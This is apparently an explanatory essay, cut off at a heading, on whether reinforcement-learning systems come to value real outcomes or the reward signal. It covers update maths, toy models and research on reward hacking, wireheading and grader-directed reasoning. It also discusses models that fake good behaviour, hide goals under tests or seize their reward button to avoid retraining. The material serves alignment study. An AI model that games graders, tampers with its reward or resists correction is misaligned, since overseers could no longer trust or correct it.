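# Do learned values attach to world-model concepts or to the reward signal that reinforced them?

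## What would it mean to value an outcome, or to value the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a *grader* gives the result a number called the *reward*, and a training program adjusts the system to do more of what scored well. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play board games, robots that grasp objects and, more recently, chatbots and coding assistants based on large language models. The part of the system that acts is called the *policy*. In modern systems it is a neural network that takes in observations and outputs a probability for each available action. An *episode* is one attempt at a task. The grader can be a person, a short program that checks whether code passes its tests, or a second neural network that imitates human ratings. The *update* is the resulting change to the policy network's weights, the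 internal numbers that determine how it behaves.

The online essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric on which a learner trains from the target states its actions come to aim at. Textbooks commonly combine the two when they describe a system's objective as getting as much reward as possible over time. Reward is the success metric, but it may or may not be the target. A trained system is *outcome-directed* if it steers towards the states of the world that earned reward in training, and *reward-directed* if it steers towards the reward signal or the grader's verdict, even where the rewarded outcome is absent.

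The difference between valuing an outcome and valuing the reward shows when the grader is absent or makes mistakes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that when no grader is present, nothing ties a reward-directed model's behaviour to what its developers intended. If the grader is flawed, the model will choose what looks correct over what is correct.

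A *learned value* is a lasting influence on decisions that steers the system towards some represented outcome across many situations. It differs from a *value function*, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. A robot holding a can beside a bin has received no reward yet, but its value function should give a high estimate because reward usually follows a few seconds later. Policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected, often use the value function only to calculate the expected reward. In that case, engineers can delete it after training without changing how the policy acts. Other methods use the value function to choose actions, so it does steer behaviour. In both cases it forecasts reward, and a system could forecast reward accurately without valuing it, just as a person can predict what would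 please an employer without caring about it.

### The robot and the button

Suppose a trainer wants a robot that tidies up. She watches through the robot's camera and presses a button each time the robot puts a piece of trash in a bin. The press makes a computer write a 1 into a file. The training program reads the file and updates the robot's weights to make what it just did more likely. After thousands of presses, the robot tidies reliably. It could now be pursuing any of at least six things, which lie along a single causal chain.

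| What the robot might pursue | What would satisfy it with the trash still on the floor |
|---|---|
| Trash in the bin | Nothing |
| The picture from the camera | A photograph of a full bin, held in front of the lens |
| The trainer's approval | Convincing her that the floor is clean |
| The button press | Pressing the button itself, or wedging it down |
| The recorded number | Writing 1s into the file |
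| The weight update | Getting the training program to reinforce whatever the robot is doing |

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) divides the reward process in much the same way. Information about the system's behaviour (sensor data) goes into an evaluation, which yields a reward, which a computer stores and uses to change the weights. His example is a robot that makes coffee. During training, good-looking sensor data and high reward nearly always occur together, so he groups all the parts as "reward on the episode". This grouping counts the robot's camera picture as reward rather than outcome. But Carlsmith also counts a system as playing to the training process only if it understands that process. A robot fixated on the camera picture, with no idea that anyone is training it, is therefore hard to classify as valuing either the outcome or the reward.

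*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that computers often keep a log of past rewards separate from the number the training program uses. A robot that doctored only the log would get no reinforcement for it. Yet training could still produce a robot that pursues the number in the log, as long as its best available way of raising that number was to put trash in the bin, which raises both copies. Which targets survive training therefore depends partly on what the system can access.

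In ordinary training the six events happen together. The trash goes in, the picture shows it, the trainer approves, she presses the button, the number appears and the weights change. Six robots, each pursuing a different one of these events, would all pick up the can. Watching them for longer would not show which robot was pursuing which event, as long as putting the trash in was the easiest way to bring about each one.

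A standard remedy for a system that has learned the wrong target is to add training situations where the wrong target and the right one call for different actions. If the robot has learned to collect red things because all the trash so far was red, the trainer can scatter some red toys and withhold the button press when the robot bins one. This remedy may fail for a reward-directed robot. Højmark and colleagues explain that a policy that correctly anticipates the grader will score well in the new situations too, so training cannot penalise it.

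*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* develops this difficulty using a formal model of an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes. When people send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion. This result applies to an agent that reasons about what its goal must be, and it doesn't show whether a trained network does anything similar.

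### Two tests

To tell whether an agent values the outcome or the reward, someone has to separate the two. The alignment researcher Alex Turner offers a behavioural test. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward with the task undone over completing the task for no reward.

To test the robot, the trainer might put trash and a bin on one side of a room and the live button within reach on the other, after teaching the robot that tidying will earn no reward today. By this test, the robot is reward-directed if it repeatedly heads for the button in many different rooms, and not if it keeps tidying.

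This test doesn't require looking inside the robot, and Turner's definition doesn't require that the agent represent reward or plan for it. But a robot that has never learned what the button does will tidy whether or not it values reward, so its choice doesn't show what it values. Pressing the button can also have more than one motive. Carlsmith distinguishes *terminal* pursuit of reward, like that of an employee who simply likes good performance reviews, from *instrumental* pursuit, like that of an employee who wants good reviews to get a raise and a nicer house. A robot that values clean floors might press the button because it expects a low score to lead to retraining that would stop it caring about floors.

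A capable system may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues report a language model whose reasoning favoured the users' preference over the grader's because graders would reward this. The answer looked directed at the outcome, but the model's stated reason for it was the reward.

A behavioural test can also distinguish neighbouring links of the chain. Mallen and Shlegeris describe what some researchers call honest tests, in which developers credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A system that pursues reward accepts the offer, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it, but one that pursues its own continued influence, which is close to the last row of the table, declines and keeps its goal hidden.

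In the other kind of test, which is mechanistic, the experimenter changes something inside the network and leaves the room alone. To tidy well, the robot probably uses an internal pattern that represents the position of the bin. It may also have one that represents whether the button is live. Suppose the experimenter finds both and can change one at a time. If she shifts the bin pattern two metres to the left and the robot carries its can two metres to the left, that pattern guides the action. If she switches the other pattern to "button dead" and the robot puts the can down, the prospect of reward contributed to the tidying. If the robot keeps tidying, it probably did not, at least on that occasion.

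Finding such patterns in a large network is hard, and Højmark and colleagues use an indirect method. They train two copies of a language model further on invented documents, so that one copy comes to believe that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the other comes to believe the opposite. They then measure how differently the two copies behave. Reward-seeking, their term for being reward-directed, is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A model can be more reward-seeking on some inputs than on others. For example, it might follow habits of pleasing the user in casual chat but reason about graders when it writes code.

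A well-meaning model might also change its behaviour if it took the grader's preferences as evidence of what people want. The documents therefore describe a second party, such as users or the company's leadership, with the opposite preference. This gives a model that cares about what people want a reason to side with that party against the grader.

The behavioural and mechanistic tests can classify the same robot differently. If the robot bumped into the trainer's round, red button early in training, the resulting updates could give it a habit of touching round red things. It would then choose the button over the trash every time. On Turner's definition, it is a reward optimiser. Højmark and colleagues would not call it a reward-seeker, because they require the policy to represent the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process, and this robot represents little besides redness. Which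 definition is better depends partly on the purpose, but the robots they pick out will behave differently later. If the button were painted green, this robot would lose its habit, while a robot that represents what the button does would still press it.

### Heuristics with no target behind them

The red-button robot does not pursue clean floors, nor does it pursue reward in any rich sense. A trained system may have only *heuristics*, learned tendencies to act in a certain way when a certain feature is present. *Physics of RL*, an online essay that models mathematically when training should favour reasoning about reward, describes the limiting case, a policy that has memorised a look-up table of good actions for every training environment. Such a policy can earn the maximum reward without any concept of reward or of a tidy floor.

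Real policies are less extreme. Mallen and Shlegeris borrow an illustration from Turner, in which a pattern in a robot's network fires when trash appears near the centre of its visual field and triggers a grasping routine. With a second pattern that opens the gripper near a bin, and a third that makes the robot wander when nothing is in view, the robot will clean a room. The trainer can test whether it has learned to value trash being in the bin by putting the bin behind a closed door. A robot that values this outcome should try the door, or at least search. A robot with only the three heuristics will wander about holding the trash, perhaps until it passes something that looks like a bin.

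The line between the two is not sharp. For Mallen and Shlegeris, a "motivation" can be as narrow as a tendency to close an open bracket. When they ascribe a motivation, they are predicting behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism that produces it. They call a patchwork of narrow motivations a *kludge*, and they think a good enough one could earn as much reward as any single overarching aim if training uses only a handful of kinds of reward function. If training keeps presenting new situations, a kludge has no ready response to many of them and earns less reward than broader motivations do.

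### Why reward hacking does not settle the matter

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It does not prove that a system cares about reward, though people sometimes treat it as proof. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a trained agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues do not count this as reward-seeking, because an agent can learn to circle without having any notion of a grader.

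The trash robot could do something similar. If the trainer replaces herself with a counter on the lid, the robot may learn to tip the bin out and fill it again. It might be pursuing the number on the counter, or it might equally be pursuing trash going into a bin, an event in the world that earned reward and now happens more often. It might also have learned one more heuristic.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the post by Mallen and Shlegeris, lists motives that could lie behind the same hack: a desire for reward, a desire for apparent success, a kludge of narrower aims, or a plan to earn reward now to gain power later for an unrelated end. These motives lead to different behaviour later. A more powerful system with a coherent desire for reward would have an incentive to find new ways of getting it as they became available. A kludge tuned to its training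 tasks would be unlikely to carry out a competent strategy of an unfamiliar kind.

*Wireheading* seems more telling, since the system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Definitions of the term vary. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses it only for rewriting the code of the reward function. The survey calls it feedback tampering when the system influences the people whose judgments train a reward model, and input tampering when it manipulates what the reward function takes in, as with the photograph in front of the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups wireheading and feedback tampering together as two ways of tampering with the reward function. Leo Gao's post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates input tampering from ordinary reward hacking, in which the agent arranges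 the world so that the reward function gives a high value to something its creators did not mean to encourage.

Even the clearest cases of wireheading leave the question of motive open. A discussion in the comments on *Physics of RL* shows why. The essay contrasts taking actions that lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process and optimising for that. A commenter replied that this blurs two distinctions: whether the system plans with foresight, and whether it treats the grading process as a part of its environment that it can interfere with or acts as if the process were fixed. The commenter's example is an agent whose task is to make its user healthier, with a reward computed from heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

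| | Grading process as part of the environment | Grading process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Foresight** | The agent plans to seize its reward signal, behaves well until it can, then sets the signal as high as it will go | The agent plans to force the user into endless exercise, behaves well until it can, then does so |
| **No foresight** | The agent happens to interfere with its signal a little, training reinforces this, and the interference grows into a reliable habit | The agent happens to game the health formula a little, training reinforces this, and it ends up coercing the user |

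Both cells on the left are wireheading, but only the agent with foresight needs to have any idea of what it is getting. The other gets there through a series of accidents, much as the trash robot came to like a red button. The agent at the top right has a great deal of foresight and does terrible things to its user, but it never touches the reward signal because it pursues the user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

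The essay that drew the original contrast explicitly makes no claim about how a model conceives of reward. The model might think of it as what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or the number in a particular place in memory. Good conduct doesn't rule out reward-seeking either. An agent that suggests sensible exercise routines and encourages its user, as its designers hoped, could be doing so for the sake of the reward.

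## What does a reward change inside a network?

When the trainer presses her button, a number is saved to the file. The training program reads it and calculates a small change to each weight in the robot's policy network. The network itself does not receive the number as input. *Credit assignment* is the part of this calculation that determines which weights change and in which direction. Policy gradient methods do this with a short rule. REINFORCE, an algorithm published in 1992, uses the rule with few additions, and the methods now common for training language models are refinements of it.

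### The update rule

Take a situation in which the robot can choose among several actions. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, and R(a) for the reward that the action earns. The average reward is then

J = Σ π(a) × R(a)

To raise J, the training program needs its gradient, written ∇J. This is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast J would rise if that weight went up slightly. The rewards do not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities respond:

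∇J = Σ R(a) × ∇π(a)

This sum runs over every possible action, but the robot takes only one at a time. A fact from calculus gets round the difficulty: the gradient of a logarithm, ∇log π(a), equals ∇π(a) divided by π(a). Substituting it gives

∇J = Σ π(a) × R(a) × ∇log π(a)

Each term now includes the factor π(a), which is how often the robot takes that action. So the program can let the robot act, compute R(a) × ∇log π(a) for whatever it did, and get the right gradient on average. The division by π(a) compensates for rarity, so an action that the robot tries once in a hundred attempts is weighted by a hundred each time.

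With one refinement, the replacement of the reward by the *advantage*, this becomes the standard update:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The learning rate is a small number, chosen by the engineers, that keeps each step short. The advantage is the reward minus a *baseline*, which is usually an estimate of the expected reward. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much more likely the action would have been if that weight had been slightly larger. A standard procedure called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass, working backwards from the action through the network.

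The reward affects the weight update only through the advantage, a single number that can lengthen, shorten or reverse the step. The gradient, which depends on how the network computed the action, determines the line along which the weights move. Suppose one trainer rewards a robot because the floor is cleaner, and another because she likes the way its arm moves. If both give a reward of 1 to the same action in the same situation, with the same weights and baseline, the two updates are identical.

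In practice, the program adds up the updates from many attempts before changing the network. The rewards determine how much each attempt counts, so they influence the overall direction, but only by weighting the directions that the attempts supplied.

### Why an expected reward changes little

Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on which action the robot takes. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so a push that favours every action equally cancels out. The baseline can be a running average of past rewards, which the tutorial *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* describes, or the output of a value function.

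Early in training, when the robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten, an accurate baseline is 0.1 and a success has an advantage of 0.9. When it succeeds 99 times in 100, the baseline is 0.99 and a success has an advantage of only 0.01. The same button press now has a ninetieth of the effect it had before. A failure now has an advantage of −0.99, so one failure has 99 times the effect of one success.

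A reward that exactly equals the baseline changes nothing in the network. This happens routinely with methods that run the same task several times and use the group's average score as the baseline. According to Amazon's developer documentation for AWS, pass-or-fail tasks produce many groups in which every attempt scores the same, and these groups provide no gradient.

This means that once the robot tidies reliably, training largely stops shaping its motives. Even if the trainer keeps pressing the button for another year, the mixture of motives behind the tidying will stay roughly the same unless those motives begin to produce different results.

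### Does reward strengthen whatever earned it?

This process is often described as reward reinforcing the computations that led to it. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) illustrates the idea with a person eating pizza. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", more likely in similar situations. If the person was thinking about pizza and friends, those thoughts are reinforced, but thoughts about reward are not unless the person was having them too.

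The update rule supports part of this description. An example is a very small network that controls whether a robot grasps. It has three internal signals, each either on (1) or off (0), and each connected to the grasping action by a weight. The network multiplies each signal by its weight and adds the results, and a higher total makes grasping more probable. In the case below, the total is 1.0, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73. The robot grasps, the advantage is 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1.

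| Signal | State | Weight before | Contribution to grasping | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash in view | On | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.013 |
| Radio playing | On | 0 | 0 | +0.013 |
| Trainer's button live | Off | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The weight from the button signal does not change. The signal was off, so a slightly larger weight would not have affected the action, and its entry in the gradient is zero. Similarly, if a unit deeper in the network is off and small changes to its incoming weights would leave it off, those weights get no update. When a program contains a fork, the gradient is computed only through the branch that ran, so it carries no information about how well the other branch would have done. A scheme for seizing the button therefore gets no reinforcement from the reward it would have earned if the robot had tried it.

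This protection is limited because networks rarely use separate weights for each behaviour. When behaviours share weights, an update that reinforces one can also alter another that was inactive at the time.

The radio fits the popular description less well. It did not help put the can in the bin, and because its signal had a weight of zero, it did not contribute to the decision either. Yet its weight rises exactly as much as the trash signal's. This is because the gradient measures the effect a slightly larger weight would have had, and since the radio signal was on, that effect would have been to make grasping more likely.

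Over many attempts, most such accidents cancel out. If the radio also plays when there is no trash, the robot will sometimes grasp at nothing, earn no reward and get a negative advantage, which pushes the radio's weight back down. But if the radio plays whenever there is trash and never otherwise, nothing pushes its weight down, and it keeps growing along with the trash's weight. During ordinary training, the prospect of a button press accompanies trash just as consistently. If the network represents that prospect while it tidies, the update rule can't credit the trash without also crediting the prospect.

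Credit assignment is even less precise in long episodes. A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, and each token is an action. When the only verdict is a pass or fail at the end, the simplest methods apply the same number to every token, including those in a digression that didn't help the answer. AgileRL's *Multi-turn finetuning with LLMPPO, LLMREINFORCE, and GRPO*, a guide for developers, contrasts two widely used methods. GRPO, which compares a group of attempts with one another, gives uniform credit across an episode, while PPO uses a value function to give each turn its own advantage. Under uniform credit, a remark about what the grader probably wants becomes more likely whenever it occurs in a successful answer, whether or not it helped. Failures cancel this gain only if the remark appears in them about as often.

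### Turner's correction

The radio example also shows that an update can create a new computation. Before the update, no computation in the network ran from the radio to the arm, and afterwards a faint one did. For this reason, Turner corrected his essay on 15 November 2022. He had originally written that in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces "antecedent computations", meaning those that came before it. He added a note that this is not true in general, and revised the text to describe reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

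Before the correction, Turner argued that an agent that doesn't think about reward before receiving it could not become a reward optimiser, because there would be no thoughts about reward for credit assignment to reinforce. The revised text replaces this impossibility claim with a judgement about likelihood. A network might represent the fact that pizza is rewarding without acting on it, and an update could connect that representation to the movement of picking up a slice. Turner now says only that this is one possible direction among several, and that the most direct route to valuing reward starts from an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

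He makes this judgement because he thinks updates build more easily on concepts the network already has. An animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general, because it has most of the machinery it needs. If so, a robot with a well-developed representation of trash and only a weak one of the button should learn mostly about trash. The argument depends on what the network represents when training begins. If a network began with a clear concept of its grader, the same argument would equally favour values attached to reward.

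### Three patterns of thought

A simple model quantifies this dependence on the starting point. Suppose the robot's network falls into one of three patterns of thought at the start of each attempt. In the outcome-directed pattern (starting probability 0.10), the robot works out how to get trash into the bin. In the reward-directed pattern (0.01), it works out how to get the trainer to press the button, and concludes that it should put trash in the bin. In the ineffective pattern (0.89), it wanders about. The first two patterns earn a reward of 1, and the third earns 0.

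The network chooses among the patterns by *softmax*. Each pattern has a score, called a *logit*, and its probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three. Training adjusts the logits. Raising one pattern's logit by a tiny amount raises that pattern's probability and takes a proportional share from all of them. When the effects on average reward are added up, the gradient for each logit comes out as

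update = probability × (reward − mean reward)

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive this formula for a model that mixes several fixed policies. The term in brackets is the advantage, with the mean reward as the baseline. It is multiplied by the factor in front because a pattern gets credit only on attempts in which it occurs.

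With the starting probabilities above, the mean reward is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. The middle column of updates below uses that mean. The last column shows the updates if the outcome-directed pattern earns only 0.8 on average, which lowers the mean reward to 0.09. This could happen if the trainer sometimes overlooks a can that went into the bin, while the reward-directed pattern makes sure she is watching.

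| Pattern | Starting probability | Update if both effective patterns earn 1 | Update if the outcome-directed pattern earns 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-directed | 0.10 | +0.089 | +0.071 |
| Reward-directed | 0.01 | +0.0089 | +0.0091 |
| Ineffective | 0.89 | −0.0979 | −0.0801 |

When both effective patterns receive a reward of 1, they have the same advantage, 0.89. The outcome-directed logit still rises ten times as fast because that pattern is ten times as common. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the reward-directed logit would rise ten times as fast instead.

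### The likelier pattern pulls ahead

A tenfold difference in updates widens the gap between the two effective patterns. With a learning rate of 1, a single update raises the ratio of their probabilities from 10 to about 10.8. By the time the ineffective pattern has shrunk to 1%, the ratio is roughly 250.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this holds generally in a continuous-time version of the model, in which the updates are infinitely small and follow the exact average gradient. If two options share the highest reward and one starts out more likely, the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps increasing as long as a worse option exists. Edward James Young of Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, gives a shorter proof of this effect, which he calls "rich-get-richer", in a 2026 essay on toy models of reinforcement learning. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference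 between the two logits, which grows at a rate equal to the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the shared advantage. Both factors start positive and stay positive, because the growing ratio keeps the more likely option ahead and the worse option keeps the mean reward below the highest reward.

The proof does not establish that the likelier option ends up with all the probability, and Barzdukas and colleagues leave that question open. In Young's simulations, that option comes to dominate. The table above suggests why. The updates in each column sum to zero, so as the losing pattern's logit falls without limit, the sum of the other logits must rise without limit, and the largest of them rises fastest.

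The rich-get-richer effect also depends on the learning rule. Barzdukas and colleagues show that two equally rewarded options keep their original ratio under natural gradient ascent, a variant that rescales each step according to how much it changes the probabilities. The robot would then end up reward-directed in about one attempt out of eleven, whereas with the ordinary gradient it would almost never do so. Under both rules, the reward gives no help to the rarer of two equally successful motives.

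### When one motive pays better

When the outcome-directed pattern earns only 0.8, the reward-directed pattern has the larger advantage, 0.91 against 0.71. It still gains more slowly at first because it is so rare. But Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that in the continuous-time model, every option that earns less than the best eventually shrinks to nothing, however common it was at the start. The same result follows directly from earlier, more general work on softmax policies.

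The reward-directed pattern can take a long time to overtake the outcome-directed one. In this example, with a learning rate of 1, the equations give the outcome-directed pattern more than 90% of attempts within about 20 updates. The reward-directed pattern is then still at about 1%, and it shrinks to about 0.3% over the next few hundred updates. By then the ineffective pattern has almost gone and the mean reward is close to 0.8, so the outcome-directed pattern has almost no advantage, while the reward-directed one still has an advantage of about 0.2. The reward-directed pattern then grows, but very slowly because it is so rare. It overtakes after about 2,000 updates, and its rise from 10% to 90% of attempts takes fewer than 100 updates. Someone who inspected the robot at update 500 would find it outcome-directed more than 99% of the time and see no sign of the coming change.

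Young uses the same two rewards to model a choice between honest work and reward hacking. The network can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully, but a hack always works. If both strategies start out equally likely, the network learns to hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the network learns the faithful solution and turns to hacking only under prolonged training. In this model, a low enough starting chance of hacking therefore delays hacking, and whether the delay is long enough depends on when the developers stop training.

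These trajectories assume that every update follows the exact average. Real training estimates the average from a limited number of attempts, so chance affects which patterns get credit. If the program tries a task eight times per update, a pattern with a probability of 0.01 will appear in only about one group out of thirteen and get no credit in the other twelve. If it appears and is the only success among the eight, it gets all the credit for that update and will appear more often afterwards.

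Young simulated this with twenty runs from a single starting point, where the two best options were equally likely. Under the exact gradient, those options would have stayed equally likely. With sampling, the runs drifted apart, and whichever option came up more often in the first few steps tended to keep its lead. The runs spread further apart with smaller groups of attempts and a higher learning rate. In the hacking example, some starting points that led to honest work under the exact gradient led to hacking in a fraction of the sampled runs. Two robots with the same design, trainer and rewards could therefore come to pursue different things because of what each happened to try first.

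### Reward does not distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour

The three-pattern model assigns reward to motives as though they were actions, but the grader scores what the robot does. A motive's average reward is the sum, over all the actions it might lead to, of each action's probability times its reward. Two motives that lead to the same actions with the same probabilities therefore have the same average reward, and the update formula treats them alike. Even a grader that judges behaviour perfectly gives an outcome-directed robot and a reward-directed one equal reward for the same tidying.

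Young built a simulation around this point, using an imaginary model with three kinds of cognition. An ineffective kind usually failed at the task. An aligned kind usually succeeded, both in training and in new situations. A misaligned kind matched the aligned one in training but behaved differently elsewhere. Young illustrates the difference between the last two with a system that completes coding tasks because it wants to help the user and one that completes them because it wants a high reward.

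He ran the simulation three times, with the same low success rate at the start but a different split between aligned and misaligned cognition. In training, all three runs went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding along the same curve. In new situations, only the run that had started with more aligned than misaligned cognition behaved well. The starting mixture accounts for the whole difference, but that follows from how he set up the model, so it isn't evidence that real systems behave this way. Barzdukas and colleagues produced a comparable effect in real language models, which they had first trained to act as mixtures.

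Training begins to favour one motive over another as soon as they lead to even slightly different behaviour during training. Young gives the example of a model that fakes good behaviour for hidden reasons. If the model occasionally fails to keep up the act, honest motives will account for its rewarded actions slightly better than scheming ones, and might grow stronger even if they start out much weaker. By the same reasoning, training would favour the reward-directed robot wherever the trainer's judgement is poor, as when she overlooks a can. A grader that reads a model's written reasoning or examines its internal activity would also reward different motives differently, but Young notes that graders generally do neither.

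### What the softmax picture leaves out

In the three-pattern model, training changes how often each pattern occurs but not the patterns themselves. Real updates change the weights that produce the patterns. A robot that starts out caring about cans might come to care about trash in general. Or, as Turner's correction allows, a connection might form between tidying and a representation of the button that previously had no influence. The model cannot represent any pattern beyond the original three.

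It also gives each pattern its own logit, which training can raise without changing anything else. In a real network, the outcome-directed and reward-directed patterns would share most of their machinery, since both have to find the can, grasp it and reach the bin. Strengthening one would strengthen much of the other, which could slow or prevent the leading pattern from pulling ahead. A network also doesn't have to use only one pattern per attempt. Young suggests that several motives might contribute to the same action.

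The model has only one task, so it cannot represent a motive that many tasks reinforce at once. It also omits features of practical training, such as PPO's limit on how far a single update can shift the policy and the penalty developers often add for drifting too far from the original policy. Either could suppress a rare pattern that would survive under the model's equations, or preserve one that would disappear.

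Young says that his toy models do not prove that language models will show these effects, and he proposes an experiment to test for them. Researchers would first teach a model a harmless habit that does not affect reward, such as referring to bugs in code as goblins in its private reasoning, and would vary how often it did so. They would then train the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks and measure how often the habit appeared afterwards. If rich-get-richer dynamics hold in real networks, a habit that accompanied most of the early successes should become nearly universal, and a rare one should disappear.

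## Why might learned values attach to outcomes?

If the motive behind a system's first successes tends to take over, its later values depend heavily on what it is thinking about when it first succeeds. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it is thinking about its task. He was disputing the textbook idea that a trained agent tries to maximise reward, which he had believed during his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) recalls that prominent writers on AI risk were then predicting disaster based on this idea, as though it followed from the definition of reinforcement learning.

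### From the trash to the button

*Reward is not the optimization target* describes the trash robot's training. Early on, the robot's network responds to the room, with one part identifying an object as trash and another moving the arm. Turner calls this activity "thoughts", though he admits that describing changes to a network in English is risky. None of these thoughts is about the button, because the network has never needed to represent it.

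Each time a can lands in the bin, the resulting update mostly strengthens the activity present at the time, which was about trash. After thousands of these updates, the robot has many decision-making processes that steer it towards putting trash in bins.

Eventually the robot works out that the button causes the updates, and it can consider pressing the button itself. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people here because it suggests something pleasant that anyone would want, so he replaces it with "cognition-updater". In those terms, pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, and a robot whose decisions have always been about trash has no reason to want that.

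The robot also has a reason not to press the button. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press it again, until the robot stood at the button while trash piled up. If the robot values a clean floor and can foresee this, it will leave the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most things an agent might value, and that it explains why people usually don't wirehead. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with him, adds that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. A robot that seized its reward signal for this reason would be protecting the outcome it cares about.

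The two reasons require different abilities. A robot can lack a motive to press the button simply because of its training history, but to have a motive against pressing, it must value the outcome and foresee how an update would change the robot. A robot with only a few grasping and wandering heuristics has neither motive, and it might press the button by accident and start wanting to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

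Turner expects agents to value reward weakly, alongside other things they value more, and he thinks people do too. He guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for him, because the choice closely resembles the one he uses to define a reward optimiser. However, he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

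### The blue room

Turner asks why anyone should single out thoughts about reward, even if the robot has them from the start. If the robot thought "putting this away will earn a reward" just before a success, the update would strengthen that thought. But if the robot worked in a room with blue walls, it could equally think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue". The update would strengthen that thought too, yet nobody expects the robot to end up caring about blue walls.

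The comparison is not quite fair. The walls are blue whatever the robot does, so thinking about them can't help it choose between actions, whereas the button press comes only after a success. A closer comparison would be a lamp on the bin that turns blue whenever trash goes in, and a robot might well come to pursue that light. This change leaves Turner with a weaker but still useful point, that reward is one of several things that follow from tidying and the robot has no special reason to attend to it.

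In the discussion that followed the essay, Turner gave a better reason to expect an agent's thoughts to be about the task. An agent learning to leave a maze has to turn right when the exit is on the right, but not when there is a wall there. To do this reliably, its network must compute where the exits and walls are, but it doesn't need to compute anything about the memory location that stores the reward. Training therefore has to build concepts of the task but doesn't have to build a concept of reward. This argument applies to a network that starts with neither kind of concept.

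### Shard theory

Pope and Turner extended the argument into *shard theory*, an account of how values form, first in people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, illustrates the theory with friendship in its summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A friend's smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar contexts.

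The theory combines two kinds of learning. One builds a world model through prediction. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, suggests that the brain might guess what is at the edge of its vision before looking there, and learn from its mistakes. Udell thinks any highly intelligent system needs such a process, because rewards come too rarely to teach it much about a complicated world. Pope goes further in an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He thinks most of the thinking in people and language models comes from learning to predict, and a little reinforcement learning then directs it towards useful ends.

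The other kind of learning is reinforcement. Udell describes a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The baby's inborn circuitry can detect sugar but cannot recognise a lollipop. When it detects sugar, it strengthens whatever the brain was just doing, including reaching for a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field. If crying then brings a lollipop close enough to reach for, crying is strengthened too, and the two tendencies form a chain. The sugar triggers the learning, but the resulting tendencies respond to things the baby can see and do.

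As the child's world model improves, he can predict where a plan will lead. Pope and Turner say that a shard then "bids" for plans. A juice shard makes the child more likely to choose a plan that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice. Other shards favor other plans, and what the child does depends on the combined influence of all the shards, none of which needs to do any planning itself.

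In shard theory, values attach to outcomes because a shard supports a plan based on what the world model predicts about things like juice, friends or trash. If the robot considers holding down the button all afternoon, its world model predicts a long series of updates and a dirty floor, so its trash shard doesn't support the plan, however much reward it would bring.

Udell points out that a shard can't respond to a concept that the network doesn't represent. The robot therefore can't form a shard around the button while it knows nothing about it, but once it has a concept of the button, a shard could form around that too. Udell expects simple agents to acquire many values at once, one for every represented feature that helps them get a little more reinforcement. On his account, an agent that represents reward early could easily value it along with those other features.

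Pope suggests another reason why an agent with task-based values might leave the button alone. He thinks values influence which plans occur to a person, as well as which plans they prefer. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her to safety, not of an explosion that would throw her body clear of the walls. If trained networks generate plans in a similar way, a robot with a history of tidying would rarely think of seizing the button.

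### How well does the theory fit people?

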